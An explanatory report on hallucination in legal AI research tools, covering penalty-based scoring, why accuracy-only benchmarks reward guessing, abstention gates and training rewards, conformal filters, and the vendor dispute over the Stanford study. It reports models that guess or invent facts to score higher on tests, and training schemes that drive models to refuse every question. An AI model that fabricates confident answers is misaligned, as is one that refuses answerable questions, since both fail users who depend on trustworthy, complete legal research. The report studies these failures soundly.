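Each penalty has a different best policy, even though the tool's knowledge is the same in every row. A vendor who tunes a product for one penalty may therefore choose the wrong settings for a customer for whom errors do more harm.

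Real tools have to estimate these probabilities and often get them wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors and proposed a separate threshold for each category of data. By analogy, if a legal tool's confidence is reliable for statutes but too high for conflicts between courts, it might need a higher threshold for the conflicts.

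### Applying the penalty to the 2024 tools

Incomplete responses score 0, so each tool's total is its number of accurate answers minus $k$ times its number of hallucinated ones. The last column gives the penalty $k$ at which the total is zero, which equals the ratio of accurate to hallucinated answers.

| Tool | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 | 97 | 63 | −5 | 3.9 |
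| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 | 19 | −47 | −179 | 1.3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 | 6 | −28 | −96 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4, without search | 98 | 11 | −76 | −250 | 1.1 |
| A tool that never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Lexis+ AI leads the other three at every penalty, because it gave the most accurate answers and no tool gave fewer hallucinated ones. A buyer choosing among these four products wouldn't have needed to settle on a value for $k$. Checking first whether one tool leads at every penalty can avoid a long argument about which penalty is right.

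The order of the others depends on the penalty $k$. GPT-4 scores higher than Westlaw's tool until $k$ reaches about 0.6. Ask Practical Law AI scores higher than Westlaw's tool when $40 - 34k > 85 - 66k$, which means $k$ is above about 1.4. By then both have negative totals, so a tool that never answered would score higher than either. Even Lexis+ AI's total falls below zero just before $k$ reaches 4.

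Penalizing refusals as well doesn't make Ask Practical Law AI the best choice. If each incomplete response loses $r$ points, it beats Westlaw's tool only when $k$ is above $1.41 + 2.41r$, and it beats a tool that never answers only when $k$ is below $1.18 + 2.18r$. No value of $k$ meets both conditions, however large $r$ is, so on these questions a buyer would always have done better with Westlaw's tool or with no tool.

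This conclusion depends on treating every incomplete response as worthless. A true answer without a citation can still give a lawyer a useful lead, and if many of the 128 incomplete responses were like that, Ask Practical Law AI's score should be higher. The crossing point with Westlaw's tool is also uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from about 0.6 to 3.6 if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. Lawyers can also choose what to ask, and a firm that used Ask Practical Law AI only for settled rules, where it gave 17 accurate answers and two hallucinated ones, would have broken even at a penalty of 8.5, though 20 questions are very weak evidence.

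Large penalties magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimated that about 3% of that test's questions had problems, such as ambiguous wording or websites that disagreed. If a perfect tool answers 100 questions and the key is wrong on three of them, it scores 97 with no penalty but 70 with a penalty of 9, because it also loses 9 points on each of those three questions. Before using a high penalty, a tester should have a second person review every response that the first grader marked as hallucinated.

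### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Many AI tests have no penalty for wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models still make things up. Their argument has two parts, the first of which is statistical. A model learns to imitate a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model trained only to imitate that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

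The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues prove that refusing is never the best choice on a test scored by accuracy alone. In their example, Model A signals when it is uncertain and never hallucinates, while Model B is the same except that it guesses when uncertain. Suppose both answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and B guesses right on three of the other 30. B scores 73 on accuracy and A scores 70, so a developer who picks models by accuracy will pick B. If each wrong answer loses a point, B drops to 46 and A stays at 70.

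"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors, as an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on a test that counts only right answers, guessing still scores higher on average than not answering.

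OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post about the paper, gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than the more cautious model's, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The more cautious model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04, and few people who need facts for work would set the penalty lower than that.

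Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks scored answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10, but its rubric may rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more specialised hallucination tests would help much, because accuracy tests would still outnumber them. They want the main benchmarks to specify in each question how confident the model should be before it answers.

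For a confidence target $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$, which is the threshold formula solved for the penalty. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 67%. The paper argues that the instruction has to state the target because otherwise developers must guess how cautious to make a model, and no single model can be best for every penalty unless it is always right.

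Accuracy-only scoring also favours a guess over a refusal when a research tool's search finds nothing useful, so a firm that ranks legal tools by their share of right answers would reward guessing. The firm could add a confidence target to its test questions, but its lawyers are unlikely to include one when they do research. It seems better to write the test questions as lawyers would and penalise wrong answers during scoring, then perhaps repeat some questions with a stated target to see whether the tool responds to it.

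### Objections to the argument

The proof about guessing is sound, but it shows only which answers earn the most points on a given test, not how strongly test scores influence how companies train models. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which changing the scoring led to a more honest model. OpenAI's own figures suggest that companies have some freedom to accept lower scores, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declines about half of the questions and is slightly behind on accuracy as a result. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on benchmarks the whole field uses.

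Telling a model to be careful may also not be enough for the proposal to work. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays after being asked to answer only if it knew. When AA-Omniscience launched, 33 of the 36 models scored zero or below, although their instructions favoured declining to answer. Neither prompt stated a numerical penalty, so neither directly tests the proposal. But a model can follow a confidence target only if it can estimate its own confidence reasonably well, and Kalai and colleagues concede that existing models may or may not be able to do this.

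They also acknowledge that three categories are too few. Right, wrong and "I don't know" don't capture the size of an error, or responses that hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask a question. These gaps are serious for long legal answers. A tool could reduce its risk of a penalty by omitting every uncertain point, and the scoring would count the partial answer as a full success. Testers who penalize hallucinations therefore also need to score completeness, or they may only replace false answers with partial ones.

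Penalties can also favour tools that refuse every question. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would have scored 0 on their index and come fourth out of 36. The most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions, and the leading models now score in the sixties, so a score of 0 would no longer be competitive. But the problem would return with a harder test or a larger penalty. Reporting coverage next to the score makes it obvious when a tool ranks well by refusing to answer.

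### What benchmarks have changed since

Benchmark practice has changed only a little since the paper appeared. Wei and colleagues had already suggested a score that penalizes errors in 2024, and AA-Omniscience later used an error penalty of 1 in its main score.

The same company also publishes an overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the October 2026 version, in which AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which was one of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised. HLE-Diamond is still scored on accuracy alone, but a separate Artificial Analysis index, for models that choose among options, includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last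 Exam with an option to decline.

The 5% weight uses the hallucination rate, which divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, so a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, which earns it about 10.04 of the 15 available points. Suppose it correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines, and made no additional errors. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% because the same number of wrong answers would be divided by a smaller total, and its points would fall to 10.00. The loss is tiny, but a developer shouldn't lose any points for this improvement. Dividing wrong answers by all questions would avoid the problem.

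## Making a tool decline when the evidence is weak

A penalty for false answers gives developers a reason to make a tool decline, but the tool needs a way to detect weak evidence. It can use the search scores, a check on the retrieved passages, a signal from the model itself, or a comparison of the draft with its citations. Developers can also train the model to decline more readily. Each method sometimes blocks good answers and lets bad ones through, and most of them require someone to choose a cut-off.

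### A cut-off on search similarity

The signal that takes the least extra computation is the similarity score that the search has already assigned to each passage. If the best score is below a cut-off, the tool declines before calling the language model. Shanivendra (2026) used this method in a tool that answers questions about US tax documents, described in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*. For most answerable questions, the best passage scored above 0.55, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Lower scores came mainly from questions that were ambiguous or that the documents didn't cover.

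A cut-off like this works when the collection has nothing on the subject, but much less well when it has plenty on the subject and not the answer, because a search always returns the closest passages, however little they help. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of asking when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. A tool needs one passage that names Bong Joon-ho and another that gives his year of birth. If the search returns the first passage and one about an award the film won in 2019, both are about the right film, but neither gives his year of birth. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) describes the same gap between similarity and usefulness in searches over tables.

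Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested how well the top score predicts a successful search, using 11 search methods and 28 datasets. They counted a search as successful if it returned at least one relevant document. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher top score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On ordinary searches by meaning, the best methods reached about 0.75. On BRIGHT, a set of questions where finding the right document takes some reasoning, every method scored between 0.52 and 0.61.

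The gap between the first and the 25th score was a better signal, because a passage that answers the question tends to score well above the rest. For one search model, using the gap raised AUROC on ordinary searches from 0.58 to 0.72. On BRIGHT, the gap and similar measures reached only 0.59 to 0.65 for embedding searches, so they leave most of the problem unsolved. But they require no extra resources, so they are worth trying for a developer who now relies on the top score.

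### Checking whether the passages are sufficient

A more direct check is to read the passages. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if it supports a plausible and definite answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

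The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, since nobody knows the true answer when a user asks the question. A passage from an overruled case can therefore count as sufficient, and even a perfect classifier would accept it.

Joren and colleagues had people label whether the passages in 115 difficult question-passage pairs were sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a classifier with one worked example in its instructions, matched 93% of the labels. The team advises against declining every question whose passages the classifier labels insufficient, because the models they tested still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the model could answer without the passages, sometimes the passages supplied the one fact it lacked, and sometimes it guessed right on a yes-or-no question.

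They instead fed the classifier's verdict and the model's own estimate that it was right into a simple statistical model that predicted hallucinations, and declined to answer when the risk was too high. This raised accuracy among answered questions by 2% to 10% in many comparisons, but it added nothing for one weak model on one hard dataset. All of these models are now old. The stricter rule may still be better in law, where the user needs an authority to cite.

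Running a large model on every question to check the passages is slow. Chen, Hua and Xiao built a faster scorer, RINSE, from three small components. One looks for support for each part of the question, one looks for any text that could be an answer, and one evaluates the passages together. RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds per question. When given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, it scored the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for GPT-6 Luna using the prompt from *Sufficient Context*. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-6 Luna because it could only give yes-or-no verdicts. It often gave both sets the same verdict, and each tie counted as half.

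RINSE did less well as an actual gate. With RINSE in front of them, 12 language models answered 51.1% of insufficient questions, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of sufficient ones, down from 86.1%. So it stopped about one in five of the answers it should have stopped, and about one in eleven of those it should have let through.

Anyone who sets a cut-off for such a scorer needs examples with reliable labels. A common shortcut is to treat the passages as insufficient whenever the search missed the document that the test's authors had marked as relevant. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested the shortcut with four search methods. With the weakest, 28% of the supposedly insufficient sets did contain the answer, usually in some other document, and with the strongest the figure was 72%. Under these labels the best detector appeared to be a search score that never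 reads the documents. Chen, Hua and Xiao used a similar rule in one of their own tests, on real search results, so that result deserves some caution. (The figures above come from other tests.)

### Telling the model to decline

The next option is to tell the model to decline if the passages don't contain the answer. This takes one sentence and has no numerical cut-off, so the developer can adjust it only by changing the wording. Xie and colleagues, whose finding that search makes models less willing to decline appears above, tried several versions on six models from 2024 and 2025:

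| Change to the tool | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Instruction that declining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Examples of good refusals | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Model first judges whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Invented documents stating that there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% |

The three prompts raised scores by 10 to 13 points on the unanswerable questions and lowered them by less than two points on the others, which is a good trade for most professional users. Even with the prompts, more than a third of the unanswerable questions still got an answer.

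Setiawan compared five policies on three small models, using the matched supportive, degraded, missing and misleading passages described earlier. The models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the strongest current models may behave differently. Under two of the policies, the model answers the question again from memory, without passages. With one, the tool declines if the two answers differ. With the other, a separate small model checks whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory, and the tool declines if one does. Both policies keep the first answer if the model isn't confident in its memory.

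| Policy | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, supportive passages | Wrongly declined, degraded passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of declining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Decline if the passages are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Check passages against the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

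(The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with supportive passages.)

When the answer was missing, the plain instruction worked almost perfectly, and the models answered at most 1% of the questions. With one misleading passage, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The instruction was to check whether the passages contained an answer, and these did, though it was wrong. On the supportive passages, the instruction also turned 378 answers into refusals, and 46% of those answers had been right.

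The two memory checks caught far more of the misleading cases, but they discarded about half of the good answers when the passages were degraded. They also depend on the model's memory, so they find no conflict when it contains the same error as the passage. Setiawan offers them as diagnostic baselines and doesn't recommend using them in a product.

Chen, Hua and Xiao got much worse results from a similar instruction. Their 12 models answered between 40% and 99% of the questions whose passages didn't contain enough information. Some models were tiny, but even the largest, with 32 billion parameters, answered 49%. The difference between the studies probably comes from the passages. Those in the first study contained no trace of the answer, whereas many in the second were near misses that lacked one of the facts needed for the answer or contained something that looked like an answer. Near misses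 are common in legal research, so the second result seems the better guide to what a lawyer should expect from an instruction alone.

### Measuring the model's confidence

A tool can also estimate how sure the model is by asking it for the probability that its answer is right, or by asking the question several times and checking how often the answers agree. Agreement is a useful sign because a model that is making something up will often give a different answer each time.

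Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate from three such measures, each between 0 and 1. $A$ is the share of three sampled answers that agree, $P$ is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and $C$ is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if

$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55$$

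The experiment compared no instruction, an instruction to abstain, the gate, and both together. It used 50 questions, ten of them answerable. The other forty had no relevant text, conflicting sources, related text without the answer, or a prompt that demanded a confident reply. All three models are old. The table gives the number of hallucinated responses out of 50:

| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
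|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Hintsanen concludes that neither mechanism is enough by itself, but these figures only weakly support that. Adding the gate to the instruction made no difference for two of the models and improved the result on one question for the third. The instruction's reported weakness is that two models declined 10% of the answerable questions, which is also only one question out of ten. The gate did better in a second test, which had 100 questions and no supplied text. It blocked all 100 answers, while the instruction made GPT-3.5-turbo decline only 62 times. Part of that success is automatic, since $C$ is always zero without text.

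When two sources conflicted, the gate failed to stop GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on seven questions out of ten, because the models consistently repeated one source's answer. The three measures for these answers were at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, and even an answer with all three minimum values would have an $S$ of 0.54, just under the cut-off. A legal tool that always reports the same side of a disagreement between courts would also pass.

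Confidence measures are also poor at detecting missing evidence. Chen, Hua and Xiao tested four measures that examine a generated answer, using questions about invented news that no model could have memorised. With a small model, the measures ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones only 50% to 52% of the time. The model was about as confident in answers that its passages didn't support as in answers they did support.

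### Why a model answers anyway

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to find out why a model would answer even when its internal state reflects a gap in the evidence. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible next word (or piece of a word) a score. The researchers took the highest score among words that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest among those that could begin a refusal, such as "Insufficient". In 97.6% of cases, the model answered if the difference was positive and refused if it was negative.

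The margin in favour of answering was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did have some information about the gap in the evidence. To find where the decision arises, the team strengthened and weakened individual parts of each model and measured the effect on the margin. Typically, about 5% of the parts affected it. Those that favoured answering were concentrated in the earlier layers, while those that favoured refusal came later and were often too weak to change the outcome.

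Making the refusal parts up to three times as strong reduced how often the models answered unanswerable questions, from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased how often they declined answerable ones, from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier trained on the same parts did better, making the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margin. Most of that gain may come from training any detector on a model's internal state, since an existing detector of that kind averaged 79.2%.

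The explanation fits the fact that a plain instruction helps but doesn't solve the problem. However, it covers only the first word of the response and common phrases for declining, and it doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions. A vendor that runs an open model could use such a classifier, but a customer who reaches a model through a company's website can't.

### Checking the draft against its citations

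Software can check a model's draft before the user sees it. Shanivendra's tax tool requires at least one citation in every paragraph, with a document, page and passage number. If a citation is missing or badly formatted, the tool generates the answer again with firmer instructions, and it declines to answer if several attempts fail.

This step only checks that a citation is present, so a paragraph that cites the wrong page would pass. Human review of the tool's responses to 55 questions found that the cited text fully supported the claims 94.5% of the time and that 1.8% of responses contained unsupported claims. Abstentions were correct 88% of the time. These are good results for a model with only 3 billion parameters, but the results table covers only the complete system, so it doesn't show how much the citation rule contributed. One person wrote both the questions and the paper, which is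 another reason to want a larger test.

A stricter tool splits the draft into individual claims, scores how well the retrieved text supports each one, and deletes those below a cut-off. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims as well as or better than large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

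Deleting claims can't fill gaps in a draft, and it can remove something the user needed. Suppose a draft answers the earlier question about appeal deadlines with the 30-day limit and the 60-day exception for agency cases. If the tool deletes the exception because the scorer rated its support as weak, the rest is still true, but a lawyer suing an agency no longer sees the deadline that applies. Filters should probably keep or remove a rule and its exceptions together. Chen, Chen and colleagues usefully suggest measuring how often an answer that was good enough before filtering is still good enough afterwards.

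### Training that rewards declining

Developers can also train the model itself to decline. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, as accuracy-only tests do. *TruthRL* (2025) therefore gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the penalty formula in the previous section, answering then has a higher expected reward than declining when the model is more than 50% confident.

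*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search, and varies the reward by question. A right answer gets 1 and a wrong one 0. Declining gets $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that the model, before this training, would get that question right. A further term corrects for too many or too few refusals overall. Ignoring that correction, answering has the higher expected reward when $p > 1-p$, so the threshold is again 50%. A tool for users who need 80% confidence would have to penalize wrong answers more than either scheme does.

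*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a model full marks for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model could therefore earn full marks by declining everything, but in practice Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in one set of obscure facts. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. That works out to about 18 right answers per 100 questions, down from roughly 22 before training, while wrong answers fell from nearly 80 to about 27, a trade-off most professional users would accept.

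The size of the reward for saying "I don't know" strongly affects how often a model declines. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. The 2-billion-parameter Granite almost never declined with a reward of −0.5, but declined every question with a reward of 0.3. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B declined 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

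*KARL* (2026) explains how a fixed reward can make a model decline every question. The training method compares several responses to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. On a hard question, the group often contains only wrong answers and refusals, and the refusals score higher, so training favours them. Once every response in the group is a refusal, they all have the same score, so the model stops learning and can't correct its refusals of questions it could have answered.

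Chen, Hua and Xiao argue that rewards based on right and wrong answers teach a model which facts it knows, but not whether the passages it has retrieved are enough to answer the question. This is a basic problem for a research tool, because the model may still answer from memory when the search fails. The vendor also has to repeat the training whenever it changes models. Joren and colleagues tried the simpler approach of training models on examples where the expected answer was "I don't know", but the models still hallucinated more often than they declined.

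### Choosing an operating point

Any method that produces a score lets the developer choose how cautious the tool should be by setting a cut-off below which it declines to answer. Developers usually run a labelled test at many cut-offs and plot coverage, the share of questions the tool answers, against the error rate among those answers. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and, if the score is a good predictor of correctness, also lowers the error rate.

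Suppose a firm tests a tool on 200 questions and records a confidence score for each answer (the figures are invented):

| Cut-off | Answered | Coverage | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 90% | 36 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 140 | 70% | 14 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 40% | 4 | 5% |

The best way to read these results is to look at the answers each change adds. Lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.6 adds 60 answers, of which 50 are right and 10 are wrong. That is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is less than five times the benefit of a right one. Lowering it again to 0.3 adds 40 answers, of which 18 are right and 22 are wrong. Few firms would want those, although an overall error rate of 20% might look tolerable. So 0.6 is the best of the three settings if the harm from a wrong answer is between about 0.8 and 5 times the benefit of a right one.

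The error rates at high cut-offs are estimated from only a few mistakes, so they are imprecise. With 4 wrong answers out of 80, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%. It helps to choose the cut-off on one set of questions and measure the error rate on another, because a cut-off picked for its good results will usually do slightly worse on new questions.

A signal is worth using if accuracy rises substantially when the tool answers only the questions that the signal ranks highest. Holdcroft and colleagues had a language model answer 1,384 of the BRIGHT questions from the results of each of their 11 search methods. It was right 63.5% of the time when it answered everything. Answering only the tenth of questions with the highest top similarity score raised accuracy to 65.8%, so the tool would have declined 90% of its questions to gain 2.3 percentage points. Choosing the tenth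 with the largest score gap raised accuracy to 74.1%, and choosing the half with the largest gap raised it to 68.8%. Even with the better signal, 25.9% of answers were wrong when the model answered only a tenth of the questions, which suggests that a legal tool shouldn't rely only on a search-score cut-off to prevent wrong answers.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods choose the cut-off with a statistical guarantee. When used to filter claims, they can guarantee, for example, that for at least 90% of questions, every claim left in the answer will be true.

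Suppose a tester has 99 calibration questions and has labelled every claim in the tool's answers true or false. For each question, she finds the lowest cut-off that would remove all the false claims. She sorts these 99 values from low to high and sets the tool's cut-off to the 90th. If the next question comes from the same source as the others, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among them, so the 90th value has at least a 90% chance of being high enough. In general, for $n$ questions and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, she takes the value in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

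The argument doesn't depend on the model or on how good the scores are. Bad scores only raise the cut-off, so the filter removes more true claims along with the false ones. In the extreme case, it removes every claim, and an empty answer counts as entirely true. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that answers often came out empty or useless when they set a demanding target. They recommend reporting how many answers still contain any claims.

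The guarantee is also an average over questions. Suppose one question in ten is rare. A tool whose filtered answers were free of false claims for 98% of common questions and 18% of rare ones would still meet a 90% target ($0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 18\% = 90\%$). If the rare questions are about conflicts between courts, a lawyer who asks them gets little protection from the guarantee.

A calibrated filter's guarantee no longer holds when new questions or answers differ systematically from the calibration set. When Chen, Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a smaller model's answers, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Swapping some true claims for plausible false ones had a similar effect. When they included enough false claims in the calibration set as well, the filter met its target again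 but left many more answers empty.

*Pause and Reflect* (2026) used a related method to decide whether a model should answer a reasoning problem or abstain. Two small models had error rates several times the target when the method was calibrated on an easier dataset than the one used for testing. Recalibrating with 25 labelled questions from the harder dataset brought the errors back under control, but the models then answered less often. For a target error rate $\alpha$, the method abstains on every question unless the calibration set has at least $1/\alpha - 1$ questions, which is 19 for a 5% error rate and 99 for 1%.

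Recalibration is practical because a law firm can label a few dozen questions, but it can't fix a search that misses the controlling case. The experiments by Chen, Chen and colleagues assume that the tool has the right reference text, and *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly warns that its premise about the evidence fails when retrieval fails. If the labels only record whether the retrieved text supports a claim, the guarantee doesn't cover whether the claim is good law.

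### Options between answering and declining

A tool with weak evidence can give the part of an answer that its sources support instead of refusing, provided it also states what is missing. When the tax tool by Shanivendra finds partial evidence, it can show the closest passages and explain why they don't settle the question. A lawyer can use that information, whereas a filter that silently deletes unsupported claims produces the kind of answer that is hardest to recognize as partial.

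The tool can also search again, which is sensible when the first search probably missed something, and a sufficiency score can trigger this. But when Xie and colleagues let the 2025 model o4-mini search up to 19 times per question, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches, while it kept getting worse at declining unanswerable ones. Models nearly always declined when every relevant document they found indicated that the question had no answer, but such documents made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches returned. Limiting the tool to a few searches, with a new sufficiency check after each, seems a reasonable compromise.

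If a question lacks a necessary detail, more searching won't help, and the tool should ask the user for it. In the same study, models with search declined or asked for clarification on an average of only 22.0% of such questions, compared with 60.7% of questions with a false premise. When matched questions included the detail, the models answered 80.6% correctly. A tool that asked a tenant which state they live in, for example, could often give a good answer once the tenant replied.

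## Reading published tests of legal research products

Few buyers have time to run tests like these themselves, so most rely on published results. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which product the testers used, what material it searched, how they scored unanswered questions, and which companies declined to take part or withdrew.

### The dispute over the Stanford study

The first version of the study by Magesh and colleagues, which appeared in May 2024, compared LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI with Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI searched cases, statutes and regulations, but Ask Practical Law AI searched only Practical Law, a collection of how-to guides, checklists and articles. Thomson Reuters also sold a tool that searched case law, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, but had turned down the researchers' three requests to use it. According to LawSites, a legal technology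 news site, accuracy in that version of the study was 65% for Lexis+ AI and 18% for Ask Practical Law AI.

Critics objected that the two products did different jobs. Greg Lambert, who ran knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked the Westlaw tool one of the study's questions, why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. It correctly replied that she hadn't dissented, whereas Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, Thomson Reuters complained that Ask Practical Law AI had been tested on research into primary law (cases, statutes and regulations), which was "not its intended use". Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, told LawSites that the denied requests illustrated one of its core points, that legal AI lacks transparency and benchmarking.

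Thomson Reuters was right that the first version couldn't show which vendor had the better case-law tool. But its objection is a weaker defence of Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues quote marketing in which the company promised that Practical Law would "help attorneys deliver accurate answers quickly and confidently" across all major practice areas. A lawyer who believed that could easily have asked the tool questions like the ones in the test.

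Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they quickly added it to the study. It answered 42% of the questions accurately, about twice the rate for Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated on 33%, compared with 17% for the other tool. The Westlaw tool had looked much better on Lambert's single question.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied in a post for Thomson Reuters that internal testing had found an accuracy rate of about 90%, "based on how our customers use it". The company had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford figure was lower partly because the test included types of question the company rarely or never saw from customers.

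The most obvious explanation, the 30 questions about case details and citation format, can't account for the whole gap, because even if the tool got none of those right, its accuracy on the rest was only about 49%. The treatment of incomplete answers can't either, because counting them all as accurate would raise the score only to 67%. The remainder must come from other differences in the questions or from graders who tolerated some false statements. Dahn's post doesn't include the questions, the grading rules or the refusal rate, so readers can't tell which.

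The researchers concede that their questions don't represent everyday use. They chose hard ones because those are where lawyers most need research, and because vendors claimed to have solved the problem. They add that only the vendors know what customers really ask. The 42% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the tool worked in an ordinary law office. The company's 90% could be closer, but nobody outside the company can check it. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) suggests that perhaps only people using the product for real work can find out.

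LexisNexis used the first version of the study to promote Lexis+ AI while disputing what it found about that product's hallucinations. In a post about the study, the company quoted the finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI, though it acknowledged that the researchers couldn't make a true head-to-head comparison. After the researchers added the Westlaw tool, the accuracy ratio between the two companies' case-law products was only about 1.5 (65% to 42%). Jeff Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told Artificial Lawyer that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination than the study had found, and that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems.

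### Narrow collections and poor searches

A tool may refuse to answer a question because its collection lacks the answer or because its search missed it. The vendor has to fix a search problem, but a buyer whose questions fall outside the collection needs a different product or different questions.

Magesh and colleagues attribute Ask Practical Law AI's 62% incomplete rate to its narrow collection, and their other results allow a rough check. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool had access, in principle, to every document the test required, but still gave incomplete responses 18% and 25% of the time. Those failures must have come from the search, the writing or the rules for when to answer. If Ask Practical Law AI failed for those reasons about as often, its collection would account for about 40 of the 62 percentage points. This is only a guess, because Thomson Reuters may also have made that tool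 more cautious than the others.

Poor search caused errors even when the collection was complete. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated legal term. The researchers judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated responses, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 20% of the Westlaw tool's. These are informed judgements, because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinated responses. Its search often found relevant cases that the model then misread.

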